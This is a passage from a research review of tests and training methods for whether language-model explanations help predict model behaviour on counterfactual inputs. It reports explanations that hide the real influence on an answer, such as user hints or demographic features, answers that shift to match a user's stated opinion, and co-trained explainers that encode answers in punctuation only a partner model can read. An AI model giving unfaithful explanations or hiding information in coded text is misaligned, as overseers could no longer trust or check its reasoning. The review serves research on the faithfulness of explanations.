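| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 7.8 | 30.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 8.1 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

The smallest models gave the least useful explanations, but beyond a modest size, larger models did not reliably give better ones. Gemma 3 4B had the highest normalised gain, at 36.5 per cent. Letting GPT-5.2 reason for longer made no measurable difference, and it helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 only slightly.

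Ordinary training may make a model's explanations more useful for predicting its behaviour. Mayne and colleagues tested Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released copies from each stage of training. The normalised gain was flat or falling while the models learned to predict text. It mostly rose during post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, and reached 34.3 per cent in the final 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, although none of those stages targets predictive explanations. However, this is only one family of models, and one post-training step lowered the gain.

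#### Where the gain comes from

When the task model gave the same answer to both cases, simulators wrongly predicted a change between 17 and 39 per cent of the time without the explanation, and between 12 and 20 per cent with it. Mayne and colleagues see this as a real benefit because the explanations removed errors. But an explanation could have this effect merely by making the original answer sound firm, and explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped nearly as much.

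The measured benefit of explanations also depends on the simulator. With explanations, Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0 to 76.9 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash from 79.4 to 84.2 per cent. Dividing these gains by the room for improvement gives normalised gains of about 34 and 23 per cent, so results from different simulators are still not interchangeable. However, the five simulators largely agreed on which task models had the most useful explanations.

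#### Explanations that mislead

The clearest failure came in the swerving dilemma, where GPT-5.2 reversed its choice when the men and the women swapped places. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same reversal. The experimenters collected only one answer to each question, so either reversal could be due to chance, but that is less likely because two separately trained models made the same one.

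In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned more than 50,000 dollars, citing mainly her occupation. Its explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, but the model gave the opposite answer for a Black, divorced woman who was otherwise identical. Because both attributes changed at once, the case doesn't show which of them mattered.

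Across the income data as a whole, however, explanations were no more likely to mislead when race, sex or age changed than when it stayed the same, but they were more likely to mislead when education or occupation changed. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most failures occur because it is difficult to describe how a model weighs the features that matter most to a task, and that few are attempts to conceal bias.

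#### Large differences between datasets

The average normalised gain was 42.8 per cent on the diabetes data but only 6.0 per cent on Moral Machines. Some models' explanations of their moral choices made predictions worse than having no explanation, with Gemma 3 12B's normalised gain at −30.4 per cent. Gains were also low in a smaller test with questions about social stereotypes, at 9.4 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 2.9 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The positive average therefore comes mainly from structured predictions about patients, employees and customers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no gain from two untrained Qwen models' explanations of their odd behaviour on open-ended prompts.

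#### The limit set by randomness

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, and no explanation can make a random answer fully predictable. To measure this limit, Mayne and colleagues asked two task models the counterfactual questions many times and calculated the normalised gain of an ideal simulator that always predicts the model's most common answer. The result was 77.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The real explanations achieved 35.6 and 34.9 per cent, less than half of these limits, so randomness accounts for only a minority of the shortfall from 100 per cent.

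The test also cannot reward a model for reporting its own randomness. On one dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that the two outcomes were equivalent and that it was choosing "arbitrarily". If that was true, the explanation was faithful, but it could not help a simulator predict the next answer. To check the claim, an experimenter would have to ask the model the same question repeatedly and compare the spread of its answers with what the explanation implies.

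### How the choice of counterfactuals changes the result

Many earlier tests changed one feature at a time, which can miss a wrong explanation. Suppose the bank's model approves only applicants who have both a high income and savings. It declines an applicant who has neither, and gives the applicant's short credit history as the reason. If the experimenter raises only the income or adds only savings, the model still declines, just as a reader who believes the explanation would predict. The experimenter finds the error only by changing both features together, because the model then approves the loan.

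Unrestricted edits cause a different problem because they can describe unrealistic people, and a model's answers about such people are weak evidence of how it treats real ones. When Mayne and colleagues applied an existing method that varies one concept at a time, it changed a breast cancer patient's age from her sixties to her thirties but kept the statement that her menopause came at or after the age of 40. It also gave an employee an executive position on an entry-level salary.

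For this reason, Mayne and colleagues take their counterfactuals from real data. But if income and postcode are correlated, few pairs of real applications will differ in one and not the other. Limiting each pair to two differences helps, because it holds all the other recorded features fixed. The experimenter can still use only the pairs in the dataset, though, which may lack the rare combinations that would reveal more about the model.

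A third difficulty is that the new question may depend on facts that the explanation doesn't mention. One of the examples that Chen and colleagues gave their question-writing model concerns a bee hummingbird, which could not balance a scale against a pea because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1. The follow-up question is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill. A bill also weighs about a gram, so the expected answer is yes. But if the task model is wrong about the weight of a bill, it may answer no even when its reasoning matches its explanation exactly. Mayne and colleagues object that such questions mainly test knowledge of the world. Chen and colleagues had anticipated the problem but told readers to rely on human knowledge anyway, because checking the model's beliefs about every new object would take too long. Their precision scores therefore partly measure how closely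 the model's beliefs match those of its readers.

Keeping the changed inputs close to the original reduces this problem but makes the test easier. When Mayne and colleagues allowed up to one, three and then five features to differ, the normalised gain for Qwen3-32B fell with each increase. An explanation of one case seems to describe the model's behaviour better on similar inputs than on more distant ones.

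It also matters whether the experimenter writes the questions before or after seeing the explanation. Questions written to fit an explanation are more likely to be relevant to it, but then each explanation is tested on different questions. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) points out that an explanation listing a few simple behaviours may get easier questions than one describing a broad policy. A fixed set of pairs allows every explanation to be tested on the same changes, although some of those changes may be irrelevant to a given explanation.

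Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, measured the effect of this choice by keeping the explanations fixed and varying only the follow-up questions. They built seven sets of questions from StrategyQA. Three language models wrote one set each. The other four sets each used one kind of linguistic change: replacing a key term with a related one, changing a quantity word such as "all" to "some", adding background facts, or reversing an assumption in the question.

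No single set of changed inputs gave the largest gains in every comparison. With a weaker simulator, replacing the key term gave the largest gains in four of six comparisons. With a stronger one, changing the quantity word was among the most effective methods, while adding background facts gave much smaller gains than before. The stronger simulator could already predict 63 per cent of the answers in the background-facts set without an explanation, against 41 per cent for the weaker one, so it had less room to improve. Averaged over all the sets, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for the weaker simulator and 15 for the stronger, but by only 2 points for human readers.

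A reported gain is therefore specific to the combination of explanations, questions and simulator used in the test. Chen and colleagues suggest that the people who use or develop a model should decide which counterfactuals matter to them. An auditor looking for discrimination at the bank would want many pairs of applications that differ in name or postcode, even if such pairs are rare among the bank's customers.

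### Which kinds of explanation help most

The test needs only a text and a prediction, so it can compare explanations from very different sources. Hong and Roth did this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, where a stock template beat a smoothly written sentence. Each of their 1,204 pairs consists of two questions about the same Wikipedia passage, some of which can't be answered from the passage. The simulator, GPT-5-mini, had to predict the task model's exact answer to the second question. The table gives the gain in percentage points for each type of explanation.

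| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, in a template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Influential sentence and words, in a template | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Model's explanation after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten smoothly | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential words, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

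Single words barely helped, presumably because a name or a date means little without the sentence around it. Whole sentences helped much more. Quoting the three most influential sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points, and the chain of thought helped most.

However, much of the information in the chain of thought was about the passage, not the model. Llama's reasoning raised the simulator's accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama's own answers, and by 18.2 points on average when it predicted the answers of the other two models. About three quarters of the benefit was therefore not specific to Llama. One of the study's successful examples suggests how this happens. The second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the simulator at first predicted a date. The task model's reasoning included the observation that the passage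 mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and the simulator then correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. Changing the question removed the simplest leakage, but two questions about one passage can share a trick like this, so reasoning about the first may still reveal the answer to the second.

Other studies don't find the same advantage for chains of thought. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Hong and Roth, in their StrategyQA experiments, saw a clear difference between reasoning written before an answer and explanations written after it. For the Qwen 3 models on tabular data, Mayne and colleagues found that the explanation shown to the user was consistently more useful than the reasoning behind it. The reasoning averaged 722 words and the explanation 135, so the extra length may have made the relevant points harder to find. Long reasoning probably helps most when the next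 question draws on the same material, as with the Wikipedia passages.

### Open-ended answers

All these tests depend on answers that a simulator can get exactly right or wrong. A summary or a piece of medical advice can be worded in many acceptable ways, and no explanation could let a reader predict the exact wording a model will produce. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore only require an explanation to narrow down the possible outputs. For example, if a model explains that a summary should include the key event, a reader can expect its summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics to mention the opening ceremony.

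To score this, they break an explanation into units of information, such as "key event" or "quotation". A counterfactual article counts only if it contains a match for every unit. Precision is the share of those units that appear in the model's summary of the new article. An explanation with four units, three of which appear in the summary, scores 75 per cent. Medical advice needs an extra step because the input and output contain different kinds of information. The new patient must match the details the explanation mentions, such as a persistently runny nose, and precision is the share of the explanation's suggestions that reappear in the new advice.

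Human annotators judged GPT-4 Turbo's explanations on both tasks. For news summaries, precision was 81 per cent when the explanation came first and 89 per cent when it came afterwards. For medical suggestions, it was 51 and 59 per cent. Generality was also lower for the medical explanations, at 0.20 to 0.26 compared with about 0.5 for news. A larger automated test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed the same gap between the tasks.

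Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models can describe a skill, such as summarising, better than they can describe decisions that rely on a lot of knowledge. Small changes to a medical question can completely change the right answer. For example, a model might advise someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly, but if the person adds that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the sensible advice is to stop taking it. An explanation of the first answer would be unlikely to cover this case.

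The method may partly explain the gap between the news and medical scores. GPT-4 Turbo broke down the news explanations correctly 96 per cent of the time but the medical ones only 57 per cent of the time, once listing "possible heat-induced asthma" as a symptom when it was a suspected cause. Only 52 of the 90 medical counterfactuals contained all the required details, compared with 74 of 76 for news. But precision rose to 100 per cent when the experimenters gave the model its earlier explanation and had it answer the new case in line with that explanation, so faulty parsing alone doesn't explain the low medical scores.

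The high scores for news warrant more caution. The prompt told the models to keep their summarising explanations abstract and threatened a heavy penalty for specific details, which favours explanations that apply to almost any article. Like the original study by Chen and colleagues, this one also had no comparison with readers who hadn't seen the explanation. Most people would expect a news summary to mention the key event even without an explanation, so explanations could reach 89 per cent precision while barely improving readers' predictions.

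## Training an explainer against a simulator

Researchers can use a simulatability score to train a model to write better explanations, as well as to grade finished ones. Hase and colleagues tried this in the 2020 paper that introduced leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). They couldn't train on LAS directly because it counts right and wrong predictions, so it changes in jumps. Ordinary training needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the model's weights. Instead, they used a game between two models that learn at the same time.

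### The 2020 game

In each round, the task model answers a question and explains its answer. The simulator reads the question and the explanation and predicts the answer. The simulator trains to predict as well as it can, and the task model trains to write explanations that earn a high reward:

reward = α · p(answer | input, explanation) − (1 − α) · p(answer | explanation)

"Answer" means the task model's answer. Each *p* is the probability that the simulator assigns to this answer when given only the information after the bar, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The first term is large when the simulator, given all the information, assigns a high probability to the model's answer. The second term penalises leakage, and the penalty grows as the answer becomes easier to predict from the explanation alone.

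Suppose the bank's model has declined a loan and could explain the decision in three ways. There are two possible decisions, so a simulator that isn't given the application assigns each a probability of 0.5 if the explanation reveals nothing about which was made. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Explanation | *p* with application | *p* without application | Reward, α = 0.8 | Reward, α = 0.5 |
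|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We declined the loan." | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| "The length of the credit history decided it." | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| "We judge every application on its merits." | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

The second explanation scores highest in both columns because it points the simulator to the relevant part of the application without stating the outcome. At α = 0.8, the bare answer scores nearly as high, well above the empty remark, and it ranks last only at 0.5. Hase and colleagues tried a range of values and chose the ones that gave the best LAS, which were 0.8 or 0.9, so their game discouraged leakage only mildly.

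Unlike LAS, the reward does not subtract the prediction the simulator makes when given only the input. That prediction does not depend on the explanation, so subtracting it would not change which of two explanations of the same decision scores higher.

Hase and colleagues also applied the reward only to the explanation. They did not train the task model's answers to agree with the simulator, so the model was not rewarded for making its answers easier to guess, which would have been the most direct way to raise its score. Alongside the game, the task model kept learning to answer correctly and to imitate human explanations, and the imitation helps keep its explanations in ordinary English.

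### Learning through a choice of words

A neural network normally learns by calculating how a tiny change in each weight would alter its error. Written text interrupts this calculation. At each position, the explainer assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary and writes the most probable one, a step called the argmax. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves the same word most probable, so the simulator receives the same text and the calculated effect on the error is zero. Occasionally a different word becomes most probable, and the text changes abruptly.

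One workaround relaxes the argmax. Suppose the model gives "income" a probability of 0.6 and "savings" 0.3. The simulator reads "income", but the method calculates the weight update as if the simulator had read a blend of all the words, weighted by their probabilities. The blend changes smoothly with the probabilities, so the method can estimate whether a slightly higher probability for "savings" would have helped. The result is an approximation because the simulator never read the blend.

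The other workaround is REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 1992 that does not need this calculation through the text. The model writes an explanation, the simulator's probabilities determine the reward, and the algorithm makes that explanation more probable in proportion to the reward. However, the reward is a single number for the whole explanation, so it doesn't show which words helped. The formula that Hase and colleagues give also doesn't compare the reward with an average. In the loan example, all three explanations have positive rewards at α = 0.8, so even the empty remark would become more probable, though by less.

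### What the game achieved

Hase and colleagues played the game with their two multi-task models: MT-RA, which explains an answer it has already given, and MT-RE, which explains from the question alone. To save computing time, they trained against a small simulator and ran each setting once. They then trained a larger simulator from scratch to measure the final LAS.

| Task model and dataset | LAS before | After relaxed argmax | After REINFORCE |
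|---|---|---|---|
| MT-RA, CommonsenseQA | −1.31 | 3.08 | −9.15 |
| MT-RA, SNLI | 4.34 | 3.03 | −0.61 |
| MT-RE, CommonsenseQA | −7.07 | −6.32 | −5.04 |
| MT-RE, SNLI | −15.83 | −10.08 | −10.80 |

Of the four changes under the relaxed argmax, only the rise from −15.83 to −10.08 was statistically significant. Even that rise is doubtful, because the same model scored about −5 without the game when other random seeds were used, which is better than the −10.08 it scored with the game.

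The leakage penalty reduced the share of leaking explanations from 85.58 to 75.21 per cent for MT-RA on CommonsenseQA. The simulator's raw accuracy also fell, from 92.31 to 87.68 per cent, while LAS rose slightly, which is the trade-off the reward was meant to encourage.

Training with REINFORCE was unstable, and Hase and colleagues advise caution with the results. It lowered both MT-RA scores. On SNLI, the simulator's raw accuracy dropped from 99.97 to 93.05 per cent and LAS ended just below zero, which suggests that the explanations no longer gave the simulator much information. Their word overlap with the human examples also fell by about half.

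This drift matters because two models that train together can come to use words in a way that conveys information only between them. Hase and colleagues warn that their game may encourage this. Training a new simulator for the final test only partly guards against it, because the new simulator also learns from the task model's explanations and can learn the same usage.

### Taking the explanation away before the test

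Marcos Treviso and André Martins trained an explainer for simulatability in the same year. Its explanations were words picked out from the input, which the simulator was given when it made its prediction. *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso, Martins and colleagues, 2022) reports that the explainer sometimes chose only punctuation marks or very common words, using them as a code for the answer. For example, it might choose a full stop for a favourable review and a comma for a bad one, which would let the simulator predict perfectly but teach a person nothing.

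In the student test of Pruthi and colleagues, the student can't use such codes to make its predictions, because it sees explanations only during training. They checked this with a deliberate code that highlighted the first tenth of a film review's words if the task model had judged the review positive and the second tenth if negative. A student trained on 1,000 reviews with these highlights matched the task model on 82.8 per cent of new reviews, compared with 91.5 per cent for a student trained without highlights. Highlights based on the task model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each word contributes to its processing, raised the figure to 93.9 per cent. One weaker kind of student seemed to gain from the code, but it gained nearly as much from highlights on randomly chosen words.

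Pruthi and colleagues used this test to compare existing methods. Fernandes and colleagues turned it into a training target. Their explainer combines the task model's attention patterns, of which a small text model has 48, into one set of importance weights over the words of the input. What it learns is how much each pattern should count. There are two nested problems:

student's loss = error in predicting the task model + β × mismatch between the student's attention and the explanation

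explainer's loss = the student's error on new inputs, without explanations

The student reduces its loss by learning from explained examples, and β sets how closely it must follow the explanations. The explainer reduces its loss by producing explanations that help the student learn well. Training the student fully after every adjustment to the explainer would take far too long, so Fernandes and colleagues alternate between training the two. The student takes one training step, and the method calculates how a slightly different explanation would have changed the student's next step. It then adjusts the explainer in the direction that would have reduced the student's error. The task model does not change during this process.

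On film reviews this worked much better than the 2020 game. With learned explanations for 500 reviews, students matched the task model 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 81.7 per cent without explanations and 84.8 per cent with the best fixed method. With 2,000 reviews, learned explanations gave 92.8 per cent and one fixed method gave 91.5. The advantage was smaller for images, where learned explanations gave 83.1 per cent with 2,250 examples, compared with 81.2 without explanations and 82.5 with fixed attention. When the task was judging translation quality, a fixed method did slightly better than the learned one at the largest training size.

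The learned highlights also agreed better with passages that people had marked in film reviews, although the explainer had never seen those passages. So training the explainer to help a student didn't make its highlights look less sensible to people.

It is less clear whether people learn from such highlights as the students do. A term in a student network's loss pulls its attention towards the highlighted words, but human readers have no equivalent. Pruthi and colleagues gave 30 crowdworkers 40 reviews with highlights, then asked them to predict the task model's verdict on 20 reviews without highlights. Participants who had studied attention-based highlights were right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for highlights from LIME and 75 per cent for random highlights. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with about ten people in each group, only a large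 difference could have been.

The method of Fernandes and colleagues is also hard to apply to written explanations. It needs explanations that vary smoothly, as importance weights do, and it improves an explainer based on how its explanations affect a student's whole course of learning. For written explanations, researchers have used the student test as an independent check. *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (2025) trained models to write explanations more consistent with their predictions. The consistency measure improved by 43 to 292 per cent, and the student test score by 1.5 to 9.7 per cent. The two percentages are not on the same scale, but the contrast is a reason to check any score that a model is trained to improve against one that it is not.

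### The gap that answer-only rewards leave

By 2026, reinforcement learning on correct answers had become a standard way to train models that reason before they answer. Yu and colleagues found that this training often improves the answers without improving the reasoning, so special rewards for explanations may still be needed. On many tasks, the reasoning came to have less influence on the answer, or a second reader became less able to reach the answer from the reasoning alone. In a task that involved rearranging a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate, but its reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate grids that a reader could check.

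They tried two remedies. The first was to train the model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning began. The solutions came from a stronger model, o3-mini, and left out the final answers. They tested this on eight tasks where the reasoning had ended up with almost no influence or sufficiency. With 64 solutions, sufficiency ended at about 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.1 without any. Accuracy also improved.

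The second remedy needs no outside examples. It adds a measure of the reasoning to the reward:

reward = score for the answer + weight × sufficiency (or influence)

The second reader is GPT-4o-mini, and the reasoning counts as sufficient if this model predicts the same answer with and without the question. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same.

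Both ways of reading the reasoning allow leakage, and Yu and colleagues guarded against it. Before the second model reads the reasoning, a program deletes the answer wherever it appears word for word. The reasoning could still contain a copy of the question, so that the reader no longer needs to see the original. In a stricter test, they also removed paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. But sufficiency compares two predictions by the same reader without checking either against the task model's answer, so reasoning that clearly leads to a different answer would still pass.

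### Reasoning that other models can finish

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces REMUL, a method that rewards a task model when simulators use part of its reasoning to reach the same answer. Three simulators from different model families each receive the question and the first 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the lines of reasoning. Each simulator continues the reasoning from all three points, giving an answer each time. The task model earns a point for every answer that matches its own, up to nine, whether or not that answer is correct.

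REMUL uses these points as rewards in Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), a more recent relative of REINFORCE. GRPO samples several outputs for the same prompt, then makes those with rewards above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. A mediocre explanation therefore no longer becomes more probable just because its reward is positive.

Sivakumaran and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus on 1,250 reasoning questions and tested them on four other benchmarks. In one test, they planted a hint, or cue, in the prompt, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably option A. Among the questions where the cue changed the answer, they measured the share in which the reasoning credited the cue. For Qwen3-14B, training on matches alone raised this share by 4.1 points on average, but accuracy fell by 3.2 points.

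Adding points for correct answers to the same reward made the results worse. The part for matches rose slowly, the part for correctness hardly moved, and the model often did worse on both measures than before training. This seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, who combined two rewards without trouble. The models and tasks differ, and so does the balance between the rewards. REMUL's formula gives up to nine points for matches but only three for a correct answer.

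Sivakumaran and colleagues instead train for correctness in a separate step, which excludes the reasoning text and adjusts only how the model writes its final answer. With both steps, the share of reasoning that credited the cue rose by 2.5 points and accuracy rose by 1.8. Both gains are small, and so are the tests. One benchmark has only 120 questions, so a gain of 2.6 points on it is about three questions at most.

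The variety of simulators seems to matter. On that benchmark, the rate at which the model credited the cue rose from 56.7 to 59.3 per cent with three different simulators, and to 57.3 per cent with three copies of the task model. It did not rise with one simulator drawn at random. Reasoning that only a model's own copies can follow may depend on habits they share with the model.

Cutting the reasoning short hides the formal answer at the end, but the model could still state its conclusion in the first few lines. If training had taught it to do so, it should also have needed less of its reasoning to answer correctly. Sivakumaran and colleagues measured this by forcing early answers, and on three of the four benchmarks the trained model needed more of its reasoning than before training. This is evidence against simple leakage, but the simulators might still agree because they can solve the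 question themselves. The reward doesn't adjust for what they would have answered without the reasoning.

They also trained one model directly on mentioning cues. It acknowledged the cues' influence far more often, by about 12 points for Qwen3-14B, but its reasoning affected its answers less than before training, and its accuracy fell. Evidently, training a model to admit one kind of influence doesn't necessarily make the rest of its reasoning more honest.

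### Rewarding the mention of a cause

That result is a caution for *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026), whose reward depends on such mentions. The paper turns an existing test of faithfulness into a reward that needs no simulator. In one of its examples, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and might answer "to be helpful". If someone inserts a word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model might answer "to take credit". Because the word changed the answer, the explanation of the second answer should mention it. If the answer had stayed the same, the explanation should leave the word out.

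The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. Cheah and colleagues inserted either random single words or opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is B". They balanced the data so that half of the insertions changed the answer. A model that always mentions the insertion, or never does, therefore gets only half the available reward.

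This is related to simulatability, because a reader who trusted such explanations could predict from a mention of "secretly" that the model would answer differently if the word were removed from the input.

The table gives the correlation between mentioning an insertion and being swayed by it, before and after training with GRPO. A value of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect match. "Familiar" means unseen questions from the two datasets used in training, and "new" means questions from two other datasets.

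| Insertion | Task model | Familiar, before | Familiar, after | New, before | New, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Random word | Qwen3 8B | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Opinion | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Opinion | Qwen3 8B | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

What the models learned about opinions carried over to new datasets, especially for Qwen, while what they learned about random words hardly did. Opinions follow a few fixed templates and always stand in the same place, so they are easier to recognise. Transfer from one kind of insertion to the other was weak. The largest gains were Llama's, when it had trained on opinions and faced random words: from 0.05 to 0.18 on the familiar datasets and from −0.07 to 0.11 on the new ones. (The paper's text describes the transfer that reached 0.18 in the opposite direction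 from its results table.)

Models can learn to recognise an influence on their answers without reliably learning to report it. Cheah and colleagues also trained models to say yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became much better at this within the training distribution, but their explanations still tended to be generic and omit the influence.

The scores have two weaknesses. The first is that the experimenters used the untrained model to determine which insertions mattered, and did not update those labels as training changed the model. As Cheah and colleagues acknowledge, some of the improvement may come from the model's decisions shifting towards the old labels. The second is that a program detects mentions by looking for the inserted word, so an explanation can earn full marks without saying what the word did. In one case, the question was what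 Remy, who is in a hurry to give directions, will want to do next. Inserting the word "tutorially" had switched a trained model's answer to making sure that the directions were accurate. The model explained that Remy would not worry about whether the directions were accurate "or organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation received the full reward even though it contradicts the answer. A simulator that had to predict the answer from it would probably have got it wrong.

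### A separate model that explains

In all these methods for written explanations, the task model explains itself. *Directly Optimizing Natural Language Explanations for Behavioral Faithfulness* (Malladi and Srivastava, ICML 2026) introduces OPeX, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that explains the task model's behaviour. OPeX is trained with GRPO on two rewards. Recoverability measures how well its explanations reproduce the task model's predictions on examples it has seen, and simulatability measures how well they predict the task model's behaviour on unseen inputs.

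An explanation of this kind has to state something like a rule, because it must serve for many applications and the answer to one would not help with the others. For the bank's model, the rule might be "declines incomes below 30,000 unless the applicant has savings". A rule can still fit the seen cases too closely, and the second reward is meant to discourage this.

OPeX reached about 0.99 on seen examples and 0.85 on unseen ones. It outperformed explanations written by people, an earlier explainer called *MaNtLE* (2023), and much larger models, including GPT-4o. *MaNtLE* scored explanations without a language model, using a parser to convert each explanation into a rule and apply it to the inputs. For unseen examples, however, it compared the rule's predictions with the correct labels, so an accurate explanation of a classifier's mistakes would score lower. OPeX's target is instead the model's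 behaviour, including its mistakes.

The user study is more informative than the 0.85, which is a raw score with no baseline. People's classification accuracy was 15 per cent higher with OPeX than with what Malladi and Srivastava call competent baselines. This is rare evidence that training for a simulatability score can also help human readers, though the 15 per cent is a gain over rival methods, not over having no explanation.

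OPeX is a separate explainer that learns to describe a pattern in the task model's inputs and outputs, so a good score doesn't show whether a model can report on itself. Because the explainer is separate, the task model also can't change its behaviour to suit the explanation.

### How the designs compare

| Method | Who explains | Who reads | Inputs tested | What limits leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
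| The 2020 game, Hase and colleagues | Task model | A simulator that trains alongside it | The explained input | A charge if the explanation alone reveals the answer |
| Student training, Fernandes and colleagues | Separate explainer that weights words | A student that learns from explained examples | New inputs | The student has no explanation during the test |
| Added reasoning rewards, Yu and colleagues | Task model, in its reasoning | GPT-4o-mini for sufficiency, nobody for influence | The explained input | A program deletes the answer |
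| REMUL, Sivakumaran and colleagues | Task model, in its reasoning | Three different simulators | The explained input | The reasoning stops early |
| Rewarded mentions, Cheah and colleagues | Task model | Nobody; a program looks for a word | Inputs with and without an insertion | Nobody predicts from the explanation; balanced data make constant mentions useless |
| OPeX, Malladi and Srivastava | Separate 8B model | An automatic predictor; people in the user study | Seen and unseen inputs | One explanation must serve many inputs |

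Half of these methods test an explanation only on the input that it explains. They try to limit leakage by penalising it, deleting the answer or cutting the text short, but none of these fully solves the problem. Testing on new inputs avoids most of the leakage, but ordinary data may not separate a true cause from a feature that usually accompanies it, such as postcode from income at the bank. Cheah and colleagues isolate a cause by inserting it themselves, but their method doesn't require a reader to make a prediction. Counterfactual simulation training, the method of Hase and Potts, combines deliberate changes with a reader's predictions. Self-CTRL, by Pres and colleagues, likewise scores an explanation by how well a simulator predicts the model's behaviour on related inputs.

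## Rewarding reasoning that predicts answers to other inputs

Counterfactual simulation training, which Hase and Potts published in February 2026, rewards a task model when a simulator can use the model's chain of thought to predict its answer to a different input. Unlike the 2020 game, which Hase also helped devise, the method needs no separate penalty for leakage, because the simulator already knows the original answer and has to predict the answer to another input.

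Suppose someone at the bank adds a line to a loan application: "The branch manager thinks we should approve this one." The model approves it. The counterfactual is the same application without the line, and the model declines it. If the reasoning behind the approval mentioned only the applicant's steady job, a simulator would wrongly predict that the model would approve the counterfactual too. Training makes that reasoning less likely and reasoning that attributes the approval to the manager's opinion more likely.

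### The five steps

The first step is to make pairs of inputs, which Hase and Potts did in two ways. For cue pairs, a program adds a cue to a multiple-choice question, and the counterfactual is the question without the cue. The six training cues include a named professor's endorsement of an option, a tick beside an option and a fabricated answer key. Another six cues appear only in tests, including one where the user's job depends on the answer and one where the user has consulted a Ouija board.

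For generic pairs, a language model writes a related question, for example by asking about different things or changing "most" to "least". Hase and Potts looked for questions that the task model and the simulator would answer differently. A simulator that relies on its own knowledge will predict wrongly on these, so it has to use the reasoning. The drawback is that the scores describe the model's behaviour on the questions where it is most surprising, not on typical ones.

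In the second step, the task model answers both questions separately, reasoning before each answer. It produces one chain of thought for each question with a cue and 16 for each original question in a generic pair.

The third step scores each chain of thought. The simulator reads the original question, the reasoning and the answer, then predicts the answer to the counterfactual. As a baseline, an outcome-only simulator predicts the counterfactual answer from the original question and answer alone. The reward depends on both predictions.

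| Prediction with the reasoning | Prediction without it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 5 |
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −1 |
| Wrong | Right | −5 |

The fourth step handles questions for which no chain of thought led to a correct prediction. An untrained copy of the task model rewrites the reasoning but keeps the original answer. The copy is given the counterfactual and the task model's answer to it, and has up to ten attempts to write a version from which the simulator predicts correctly. If 80 per cent of questions already have a successful chain and rewriting repairs 90 per cent of the rest, 98 per cent end up with a good example to learn from.

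In the fifth step, the task model trains on good and bad examples together. Leaving out a small constant that keeps the logarithm stable, the loss for one question is

loss = −*w*₁ log *p*(good example) − λ *w*₂ log(1 − *p*(bad example))

An example is a chain of thought with its answer, and *p* is the probability that the task model assigns to it, given the question. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the absolute values of the rewards in the table. The first term falls as the good example becomes more probable. With a weight of 5, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 would lower this term from about 3.5 to 0.5. Whole chains of thought have far smaller probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same. The second term falls as the bad example becomes less probable. Hase and Potts set λ to 0.4, and in early trials 0.1 and 1 worked about as well.

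The training data also includes the model's own answers to many of the counterfactuals as good examples, to keep those answers stable during training. The model then answers the questions again, and the cycle repeats for up to six rounds.

### Disclosing an influence without resisting it

In one example from ETHICS, a collection of moral questions, a woman eats the last donut, which her husband had said he would eat in the morning, and teases him for complaining. The task model, gpt-oss-120b, has to say whether this was morally unacceptable, and it answers yes. When the user adds "I think the answer is no, but what do you think?", it answers no.

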